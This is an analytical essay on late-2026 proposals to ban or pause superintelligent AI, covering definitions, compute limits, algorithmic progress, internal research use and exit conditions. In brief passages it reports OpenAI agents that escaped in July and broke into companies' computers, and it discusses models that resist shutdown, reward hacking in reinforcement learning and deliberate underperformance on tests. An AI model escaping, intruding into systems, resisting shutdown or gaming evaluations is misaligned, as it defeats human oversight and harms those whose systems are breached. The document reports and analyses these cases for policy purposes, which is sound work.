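Sanders announced the bill on September 3 and introduced it later that month. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) and the trade publication MeriTalk reported that he introduced it on September 3, but his office called it "forthcoming" that day, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* noted that the full text was not yet public. The sponsors unveiled the legislation on September 23, when it still had no number. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee that month and has not moved since.

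On December 2 Sanders told the Senate that AI was "a national emergency". His statement had no legal effect, because only the president can formally declare one. No vote followed. He plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027 (Curi, 2026, *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor*). He has to do so to get a vote, because bills that have not passed lapse when a new Congress begins in January.

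Democrats will then control both chambers, and at least one incoming senator, Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan, has backed similar proposals. Gioino expects Sanders to chair the Senate's health and labour committee, where he could hold hearings on AI. But both of Sanders's bills went to the Commerce Committee, which he will not chair. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto any that passed. Overriding a veto requires two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

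Other members have proposed bills that would not halt anything on the day they became law. The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to slow or shut down models it considered too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The Stop Rogue AI Act, also bipartisan, would only provide voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely. An earlier Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would have the Energy Department test advanced systems above a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the limit in the September bill.

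## Which AI systems would a superintelligence ban cover?

A company that wanted to obey the permanent ban in the September bill would first have to work out whether any of its models counted as superintelligence. The answer depends on whose definition it used:

- The Future of Life Institute, in its 2025 statement, describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".
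- MIRI, in the draft treaty published with Yudkowsky and Soares's book, means AI with enough "superhuman cognitive performance that it could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".
- Sanders and Casar, in their summary of September 3, include any system that shows, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" in "a broad range of domains or tasks". They also include AI with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

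The institute's wording comes from the statement's introduction, which describes what many AI companies say they want to build within a decade. The one-sentence demand does not define superintelligence, so a legislator could support it and still write a different definition into law.

### How the definitions differ

Sanders and Casar define superintelligence much more broadly than the institute. The 2025 statement requires a system to beat everyone by a clear margin at nearly everything. The summary only requires it to equal human performance at many things, and the sponsors do not specify whether that means the performance of an average adult or of the best specialist in each field, which is far harder to match. The words "can easily be modified" broaden the definition further, because they cover a model that would qualify only after someone gave it better tools or a little more training.

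MIRI's definition concerns the harm a system could do, which depends partly on its surroundings. The same model might be able to destroy humanity if it had internet access and a laboratory, but not if it ran on an isolated computer. It might also lose that ability if governments got better at stopping epidemics.

Four imaginary systems show how far apart the definitions are.

| Imaginary system | 2025 statement | MIRI's draft treaty | Sanders-Casar summary |
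|---|---|---|---|
| A chess program that beats every player | No | No | No |
| An assistant as good as an average professional at most office work | No | Probably not | Yes |
| A biology model that could design a virus to kill everyone and arrange its release | No | Yes | Yes |
| A system far better than the best person at nearly everything | Yes | Probably | Yes |

The biology model would be far more dangerous than the office assistant, but a ban that used the 2025 statement's wording would not cover it, because it would perform very poorly at most other tasks.

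### Would the models of late 2026 count?

No leading AI company says it has built superintelligence in the 2025 statement's sense. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios, which would mean matching people rather than far exceeding them. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that superintelligence is coming soon, so he evidently does not think it has arrived (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

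Models also still fail at some difficult work. In Ye and colleagues' August 2026 test of software proofs, no agent could prove any specification in the hardest projects. And the companies still employ human researchers, which would make little sense if their models clearly outperformed all of those researchers.

MIRI's definition probably doesn't cover current models either, though the evidence is weaker because nobody can safely test whether a model could destroy humanity. The OpenAI agents that escaped in July coordinated with each other and broke into a few companies' computers, but they were looking for answers to an assignment, and the break-ins took far less capability than destroying humanity would.

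Under the Sanders-Casar summary, a court could find that systems already on sale match human performance across a broad range of tasks and are therefore illegal. MMLU, the wide-ranging exam that PauseAI uses for one of its limits, includes law and medicine. Its designers estimated that specialists would score about 90%, and the best models passed that mark in 2024. Current models can also write software, prove that much of it is correct, and break into computer systems. Most people would call that a broad range of tasks. A company's lawyer would answer that passing exams is not the same as doing a job, and that models still make mistakes no professional would make.

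The sponsors may have raised the bill's threshold slightly before releasing it. Cappelletti, whose news agency received the text first, describes a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability and doesn't mention one that only matches it. Roll Call also uses "exceeds". Reporters paraphrase, so this is weak evidence of a change. Sanders's own description, "an artificial mind smarter than any human", is closer to the 2025 statement than to his summary.

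Even with a narrower definition of superintelligence, the bill would still cover current models, because it also bans systems with "precursor" traits. The bill, as quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, starting with the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of the six, and the ban would also apply to use inside a company.

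When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers, another trait on the list. Reason, a libertarian magazine, concludes that by the sponsors' own account the bill would outlaw the AI that frontier companies develop now. It also cites a November estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, which implies that AI alone raised the pace by more than half. Whether that counts as "greatly" is debatable, but that qualifier does not apply to "automate".

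A press release doesn't determine what a law means. A court might decide that a system automates research only if it can do the whole job without people, in which case the law probably wouldn't cover current models. But Reason's reading is also natural.

The sponsors' documents also differ on what should happen to a model that resists being shut down. The September 3 press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders puts such systems under the ban. Under the summary, the new department would instead supervise the removal of the model's ability to resist, so a company might be able to retrain the model and keep it.

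### Signs that come before superintelligence

All these definitions describe what a finished system can do, and developers learn that mainly by testing it. A government that waited until a system met the definition might have to enforce the ban against something already able to resist. MIRI's draft treaty therefore also forbids activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence.

Inspectors could test a model during training, because a large run takes weeks or months and developers save copies along the way. This would give some warning if abilities grow gradually, but it would miss any that appear later, when someone connects the finished model to better tools. A ban needs some earlier sign, and people have proposed several.

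**Computing power** is the easiest measure to check in advance, but a poor guide to what a model can do. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the limit for the Sanders-Casar pause, and nobody thinks GPT-4 was superintelligent. Algorithmic progress makes any fixed limit a worse guide each year.

**Test scores** measure ability more directly, but tests can be run only once a model exists. Companies now advertise high scores, but if a high score made a product illegal, a company would have a reason to train the model to do badly on that test, or to test it without the tools that customers would use. Regulators would have to run the tests themselves and keep the questions secret.

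**The ability to automate AI research** is closely linked to what many supporters of a ban fear, since a system that can improve its successors might lead to superintelligence before a regulator could react. Casar now seems to favour this sign. In November he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and said in a podcast interview that a "skinny bill" on it might win some Republican support. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, which uses the term once and does not define it.

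AI research consists largely of programming and running experiments, so a ban on AI systems able to do it could outlaw any very good coding assistant. A narrower law could restrict how companies use such systems, for example by forbidding a company to let AI choose and run experiments on its next model unless a person approved each one. Inspectors could check the company's records, and ordinary coding assistants would stay legal. But the approval could become a formality if the AI produced more work than the staff had time to read.

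**The developer's declared aim** can be known earliest, sometimes before the company has bought any chips. Prosecutors already use emails, plans and budgets to prove intent. But a company can stop talking about superintelligence while still building it, or might create it by accident. Under MIRI's rule, any unauthorised training run above the limits counts as an attempt at superintelligence, whatever the developer's motive. That is much easier to enforce, but it would also attribute the aim to a developer who only wanted a better translation program.

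None of these signs is enough on its own. Computing power is probably the best way to decide who has to report to a regulator, because developers know it in advance. Tests during training and evidence of automated research are better for deciding which reported projects should stop.

### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

On September 29, 2026, President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's official name for AI. His executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), applies to official letters, websites, reports and policy documents. He had complained that the word "artificial" made the technology sound "fake", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

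The order defines "Super Intelligence" the way US law already defines artificial intelligence. Giella quotes that definition, which covers machine-based systems that "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people set. Spam filters and programs that recommend films both fit. Nearly every AI system therefore counts as Super Intelligence under the order, although no system yet qualifies in the 2025 statement's sense.

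The order does not change existing laws (Free Press Journal, *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'*, 2026), and a ban with its own definition would work as before. But Trump also called on Congress to write the new name into law (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026) and gave his science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). If Congress adopted the order's meaning, a ban on superintelligence would have to state that it used the word differently. Otherwise a court might have to decide whether "superintelligence" and "Super Intelligence" are the same thing.

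The new name has already made the debate harder to follow. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", but he began the sentence with "whoever wins AI", so he was probably talking about AI in general. Pollsters who ask about a ban on superintelligence may now have to explain that the ban would not shut down ChatGPT. TechSpot reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg have started using the new name. This makes a company's stated aim less useful as a warning sign, because a company that says it is working on super intelligence might only be selling a chatbot.

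Not everyone has accepted the change. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and some federal departments use both names on the same page. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, expects Congress to reserve "SI" for large language models that have reached or are close to "the high bar of super intelligence". His usage is much nearer to the older meaning, but "close to" would still need a definition.

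### Is the word too vague to ban?

Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* describes superintelligence as "a nebulous term without a clear-cut definition". Supporters of a ban can reply that laws often forbid an outcome and let regulators set the technical limits. The US Clean Air Act requires limits on pollution that protect public health, and the Environmental Protection Agency sets those limits in parts per billion. MIRI cites the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which each country agreed the details of inspections separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency. That treaty doesn't define a nuclear weapon. The agency's inspectors track materials and treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a possible bomb.

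The nuclear comparison is a good reply to the claim that nobody can ban what they cannot define exactly, but it makes the regulator's job look too easy. Physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much computing power a superintelligence needs or what it would score on a test. Any threshold would be a guess with a safety margin, and regulators might have to change it often.

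A precise definition can also fail to cover dangerous systems. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles that had at least two features from a list that included pistol grips and bayonet mounts. Manufacturers removed some of the features and kept selling rifles that fired just as well. A developer could similarly train a model to lack a listed trait without making it much less dangerous.

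Vagueness is a more serious problem in criminal law than in a treaty, because American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. According to Reason, the Sanders-Casar bill's penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness generally means ignoring a known, serious risk. Anyone who trains a more capable model knows that it might acquire one of the six traits, but would struggle to tell when taking that risk became a crime. The sponsors could fix this when they reintroduce the bill in 2027, for example by reserving prison for people who break a limit the department has already published or who deliberately hide what they are building.

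## Do the demands reach deployment, inference and research as well as training?

Pretraining a larger model is only one way to get a more capable one. Companies also use post-training, use more computation on each answer, and look for better methods. Their own unreleased models now do part of this work.

The table shows how eight demands treat six activities. "Exempt" means the drafters said the activity could continue, and "silent" means they did not address it. For the 2025 statement and the Sanders-Casar ban, "covered" applies only to the systems they would prohibit, so companies could still train others. The two Sanders-Casar rows are based on the sponsors' summary and press accounts of the bill.

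| Demand | Large pretraining runs | Post-training | Public release | Internal use | Inference scaling | Algorithmic research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Covered | Silent | Exempt | Silent | Exempt | Exempt |
| Yudkowsky's 2023 op-ed | Covered | Covered | Silent | Silent | Covered | Silent |
| PauseAI's 2024 proposal | Covered | Covered | Covered | Silent | Silent | Covered |
| Stop AI's detailed demands | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Silent |
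| 2025 statement | Covered | Covered | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| MIRI's November 2025 agreement | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
| Sanders-Casar pause | Covered | Silent | Covered | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Sanders-Casar ban | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Silent | Silent |

All eight demands would stop some large pretraining runs. Only two cover internal use, two cover inference scaling and two cover research, with a different pair in each case. Sanders's data centre bill, which is not among the eight, covers none of these activities because it would stop only construction.

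Some of the marks are generous. Yudkowsky did not mention inference scaling, but closing every large GPU cluster would take away the chips it needs. The Future of Life Institute exempted systems already on the market, which leaves unclear what a company could do with a finished model it had not yet released. PauseAI wants an international agency to approve deployments, but does not say whether use by a company's own staff counts as deployment. On research, PauseAI only suggests that governments consider limits on publishing new training algorithms and ways of running models. It thinks governments could enforce these limits much as they enforce bans on illegal pornography.

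MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let people keep running existing models. Its definition of training methods leaves out prompting, since a prompt does not change a model's weights. But the drafters' commentary counts advances in inference algorithms as restricted research. A company could therefore use more computation on each answer, but might break the law if it developed a better inference algorithm.

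### The arithmetic of a fixed limit

Algorithmic progress is the easiest gap to quantify. If governments had set a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure in MIRI's draft, when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have been 20 times the limit.

If better methods divide the computation needed for a given capability by g each year, then after t years a developer needs 2 × 10²⁵ / gᵗ FLOP to match GPT-4. This total falls to the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP when gᵗ = 20, so t = ln 20 / ln g. If the limit stays fixed, a developer could match GPT-4 without breaking it after about 1.7 years if methods improve sixfold a year, or about 2.7 years if they improve threefold.

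Setting the limit ten times lower, at 10²³ FLOP, would delay the same result by only about 1.3 years (ln 10 / ln 6, at a rate of sixfold a year).

Yudkowsky's falling compute ceiling would hold capability still only if it fell as fast as methods improve. If methods improve threefold a year, the ceiling must halve about every seven and a half months. If they improve sixfold, it must halve about every four and a half. The next table shows how far a ceiling that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall. Its last two rows use the low and high ends of an estimate of much faster improvement.

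| Yearly improvement in methods | Time until GPT-4's capability fits under 10²⁴ FLOP | Ceiling needed after one year | Ceiling needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.7 years | 3.3 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 6-fold | 1.7 years | 1.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²¹ |
| 16-fold | 1.1 years | 6.3 × 10²² | 2.4 × 10²⁰ |
| 60-fold | 0.7 years | 1.7 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

If methods improve sixfold a year, the ceiling after three years would be so low that one H100 chip, doing 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, could exceed it in 54 days. Inspectors would then have to worry about individual chips instead of data centres. Cheaper hardware makes this worse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with sixfold better methods, that would cut the cost of a given capability almost eightfold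 each year.

A ban on research would change g, the yearly rate of progress. If it slowed progress from sixfold to 1.5-fold a year, it would take 7.4 years instead of 1.7 for a model as capable as GPT-4 to fit under the limit. At 1.1-fold, it would take 31 years. Nobody knows how much a ban would slow research, but even a partly effective one could delay such a model longer than a tenfold cut in the limit would.

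A limit on each run also does not limit the number of runs a company does. A company with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, or more than 3,000 a year, and could use most of them to test new methods. Scher and colleagues would prevent this by requiring approval and a whitelist of methods for every run of that size, but most other demands contain no such rule.

### How fast do methods improve?

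The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Models from different years are usually hard to compare, because strong models get nearly everything right on old tests and weak models fail the new ones completely. Ho and colleagues gave each model a number for capability and each test a number for difficulty. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between the two, and is 50% when they are equal. They fitted the numbers to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. With old and new models on the same scale, they could estimate how quickly the computation needed for a given capability falls. They acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe what a model can do.

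Some other estimates are lower and some are higher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several of about three- to fourfold a year, including Amodei's 2025 guess of fourfold. MIRI's treaty uses a threefold figure from an earlier paper, which covers pretraining between 2012 and 2023. But MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025, includes post-training, and finds gains of 16- to 60-fold a year.

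The MIRI post measures how fast later developers catch up with a capability that somebody has already reached, as does the GPT-4 example. Part of that speed may come from training small models on the answers of larger ones. If a treaty stopped developers from training larger models, this source of progress would eventually end, so the highest figures probably overstate how fast developers would catch up under the treaty.

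*The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, warns that changing some of the statistical assumptions could move some estimates almost tenfold. DeepSeek-V3 offers a rough check. It came out 21 months after GPT-4, took about a seventh of the computation to train, and did better on most standard tests. Threefold yearly progress would have been just enough to match GPT-4 with that much computation, so progress over this period was probably faster.

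Small experiments give a slower rate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with each combination of training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Over that period, better data cut the computation needed 12-fold and better models cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or less than twofold a year.

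One possible reason is that some methods help only large models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that improves efficiency by 10% in a 10²⁰ FLOP run but fourfold in a 10²⁵ FLOP run. If many techniques are like this, a low limit would do more than the simple arithmetic suggests, because developers below it would get less from each new idea and could not test which ideas work at a larger scale. The 1.7-year figure would then be too low, though the true figure would still be years rather than the decades many supporters of a halt want.

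### Anthropic's figures for 2026

Until recently, outsiders could only guess how much computation went into training the newest models. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released this year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years.

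That ceiling is only five times GPT-4's estimated total, although the newest models can do far more than GPT-4 could. A 20-megawatt data centre, the size at which Sanders's moratorium can start to apply, could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 weeks. The Senate bill that would have the Energy Department test systems above 10²⁶ FLOP would probably miss most of Anthropic's models from 2026. The 10²⁵ limits in the PauseAI and Sanders-Casar proposals might still cover many of them, but a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fit under 10²⁵ in about 1.3 years if the compute needed falls sixfold a year, or 2.1 years if it falls threefold.

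Within a day of Kaplan's post, a LessWrong user pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure includes post-training and called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computation. A commenter replied that Kaplan had referred only to most models, so Anthropic's largest ones could have used more. Both points are fair. Models close behind the strongest don't need very large runs, though the strongest models may still need them.

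Kaplan also called computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need chips to test new methods even when the final run is modest. A limit on a company's total computing power, or on the production of new chips, would therefore slow research as well as training, whereas a limit on single runs would slow only training. This is a good argument for the moratorium on new AI chips that Barnett and colleagues describe.

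### More capability from the same pretrained model

Post-training can greatly improve a model without another large pretraining run. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training begins. Kaplan compares this loss with scores on Anthropic's index of capability.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
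| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach o1 and o3 to work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4.5 was clearly better at predicting text but scored lower than o1 and o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were also almost equally good at predicting text, and they scored 130, 133 and 140.

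Kaplan used these figures to answer a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist for shared limits based partly on pretraining loss. He warned that such a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A model trained this way may learn to score well in ways its developers did not intend. The same warning applies to any demand that, like the 2023 letter, would stop large pretraining runs but leave post-training alone.

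Progress in pretraining has also sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, studied 13 of OpenAI's models and found that their loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so the trend may not hold for every kind of text. The loss figures alone cannot separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods.

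### Buying better answers with more computation

Inference scaling requires no training. A company can let a model reason for longer before it answers, or run it many times on the same problem and keep the best result. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem in 5% of attempts, and a test can confirm a correct solution. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%.

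This works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. A hundred drafts of a foreign policy are less useful, because a person has to judge which is best.

Early in 2025, Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned that governments in the United States, Europe and China were basing their rules on the scale of pretraining just as companies turned to inference. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast in two recent years as in the two before, and that the speed-up roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, and attributed it to reasoning models. Reasoning models combine extra post-training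 with longer answers, so these trends do not show how much inference contributed on its own.

Limits on training don't cover inference, which can use a great deal of computation. By a common rule of thumb, inference takes about two FLOP per weight for each token, or fragment of text. A model with 200 billion weights that handles 100 million tasks a day, at 10,000 tokens each, uses 4 × 10²³ FLOP a day. It would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in two and a half days.

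Developers can also use inference to produce training data. They can have an old model attempt millions of problems, keep the correct solutions and train a new model on them. MIRI's treaty defines a training run as a process that optimises an AI's weights, so the computation used beforehand to generate the data would probably not count towards the limit. The treaty partly closes this gap by including data generation among the methods that must be whitelisted.

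Inspectors would have to monitor inference as well as training to fully prevent dangerous use of existing models. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new model than to check that an old one is not doing dangerous work. They note that companies already look for users who want help with biological weapons, but are unsure how much this monitoring misses. Power use and network traffic can suggest that a site is training a model, but to learn what a model is helping someone do, inspectors have to read the questions and answers, which may include medical records or trade secrets.

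### Models that help to build their successors

A ban on public release would leave companies free to use their most capable models in private. Kaplan's charts include three Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026 that the company has not released. The November model scores well above the best one customers can buy. If a halt covered only training, Anthropic could release all three the day after the halt began.

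Internal use did not matter much when staff mainly tested a model before selling it, but it matters more now that models do some of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. They succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. Some researchers use a lot of computation on agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports bills of up to $23,000 a day for one person's coding agents.

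METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that AI had helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic. The estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR had more access than most outsiders, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so other outsiders cannot check the estimate.

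If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, the yearly efficiency gain would rise from sixfold to 36-fold, and companies could train a model as capable as GPT-4 within the 10²⁴ limit after about ten months instead of 1.7 years. This is only an illustration, because METR measured capabilities rather than efficiency. But it shows why a halt to training becomes weaker if companies can keep using their best models for research.

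The longer a halt on large training runs lasts, the more unused methods would build up. Over a five-year pause, methods would become 7,776 times as efficient if efficiency grew sixfold each year, or 243 times as efficient if it grew threefold. The first company to restart could apply all of these gains at once. On these figures, unused methods would add far more than the chips that pile up during a pause, which are critics' usual concern. Progress would probably be slower in practice, because researchers could not test the methods in large runs. A demand that also covered research and internal use would leave a smaller backlog of methods.

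People still do the parts of research that are hardest to automate. OpenAI said in its earlier *Research acceleration* report, from September 2026, that its staff set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. But METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If the need for good judgement limits research, faster coding will eventually help less.

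Nobody can yet say when that will happen. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI, which is about twice the earlier pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it. A legislature that wants to stop recursive self-improvement therefore needs to cover internal use from the start, but five of the eight demands in the first table do not mention internal use.

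### The price of closing the gaps

Internal use is probably the easiest gap to close, because only a few companies have the strongest models and they can record what their agents do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company. A law could require all of this and limit how much computation a company's agents use to improve the next model.

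Stopping automated AI research would also hinder safety work. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could work on alignment too, and a company may not be able to separate that work neatly from work on capabilities. For example, an agent that finds a flaw in how a model learns helps both. Regulators could exempt safety research, but companies would then have a reason to label as much of their work as possible as safety research.

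Research outside the companies is much harder to cover, because inspectors can count chips but a research project may need very few. One of Patel and Han's largest training runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would take a single H100 less than three hours and is a thousandth of the reporting threshold in MIRI's treaty. The top AI companies employ few researchers, but Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or even tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI.

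Deciding which research to forbid is also hard. If most of the gains in pretraining come from data, a ban that covers only new algorithms would miss them. MIRI's definition of the methods behind frontier models therefore includes choosing and generating data. But search engine companies also have to separate good web pages from junk, and a library may clean up scanned books for its readers. Such work could improve the next language model even if that isn't its purpose, so an official would have to judge it by how someone else might use it.

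Governments have tried to control useful mathematics before. Until 1996 the United States treated cryptographic techniques as a "defense article" and restricted their export. That year, in a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, a federal judge ruled that the source code of an encryption program is speech protected by the Constitution. Encryption now protects shopping and banking, and few people would want the old rules back. Supporters of a research ban can reply that encryption never threatened to kill everyone. That is a serious reply if they are right about superintelligence, but a court would also want to know why a particular paper was dangerous, and the government might not be able to explain.

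PauseAI suggests only a limit on publishing research, not a ban on doing it. The limit might stop a breakthrough from reaching people who train models on home computers. But frontier companies already keep many of their best methods secret, as Anthropic's redactions show, so it would mainly restrict universities and independent researchers. The companies closest to superintelligence could carry on as before, and outsiders would be less likely to notice a danger in their methods.

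## Who would decide that a stop is over?

If a halt covered training, internal use and research, someone would still need the power to end it. Campaigners have written more about what must happen before work resumes than about who would judge whether it has happened. The table groups seven demands by who would make that decision.

| Who decides | Demand | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar | The 2023 pause, as the Future of Life Institute's FAQ described it | Work resumes after six months |
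| Scientists | PauseAI's pause until there is a broad consensus on safety | The stop continues |
| A regulator | The Sanders-Casar pause | The stop continues |
| A legislature | Sanders's data centre moratorium | The stop continues |
| Treaty parties | MIRI's November 2025 agreement | The stop continues |
| The public | The 2025 statement, which makes public support one of its two conditions | The stop continues |
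| Nobody | Stop AI's permanent ban | The stop continues |

Only the six-month pause would end by itself. Nobody would have to be trusted to declare it over, because everyone can see when six months have passed, but it would end regardless of what anyone had learned. Scientists could weigh the evidence, but PauseAI names no body that would collect their views. The Future of Life Institute also did not specify in 2025 whether a government should measure public support with a referendum, an election or a poll.

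Under the bill proposed by Sanders and Casar, the pause would end once the new department was ready, even if every expert on the advisory board thought that was too soon. The department could still write rules strict enough to keep most large projects waiting. The data centre moratorium would end only when Congress passed a law, so the House, the Senate and usually the president could each prevent construction from resuming.

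In the MIRI draft treaty published with Yudkowsky and Soares's book, every member country must accept any change to the main text. But the technical secretariat can propose a higher training limit, and a majority of the council members present and voting can approve it. The council has 15 members and a quorum of ten, so six votes could be enough. A high enough limit would effectively end the halt. A country could object that so large an increase changed the treaty's purpose and therefore required a full amendment, but the draft doesn't specify how large an increase would need one.

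In the November version, either the United States or China could block such a change. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests several conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring. But these conditions are not in the articles on revision and duration, so the two governments could ignore them. All members would attend a review conference every three years, but only the council could change the agreement.

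### Seven ways to end an agreement

Finke's July 2026 paper, subtitled *Objectives and Exit*, studies exit conditions directly and finds that few people had done so before. It lists risks that governments might want to reduce, including human extinction, a breakdown of military deterrence, engineered pandemics and unemployment, but it does not match each objective with its own exit condition. Governments that sign an agreement for different reasons may disagree about when it has achieved its purpose.

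Finke distinguishes between ending an agreement because it has achieved its purpose and one country leaving regardless. None of the arms and environmental treaties in Finke's survey lists criteria for declaring success. They mostly set terms for countries that want to leave early.

Finke then grades seven exit conditions on four qualities. A condition is accurate if it holds only when the risk has fallen, and verifiable if everyone can tell when it holds. The other two qualities are how much freedom the condition leaves each country and whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties. The grades are Finke's judgements.

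| Exit condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
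| A condition to be written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. It is the only condition with a high grade for accuracy, the quality Finke considers most important. But nobody yet knows how to specify how much progress would be enough, so Finke recommends imposing the limits first and writing the exit condition later. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, under which countries agreed to do research and then adopted binding limits in Montreal two years later. Finke reverses the order because AI moves too fast to leave the limits until last.

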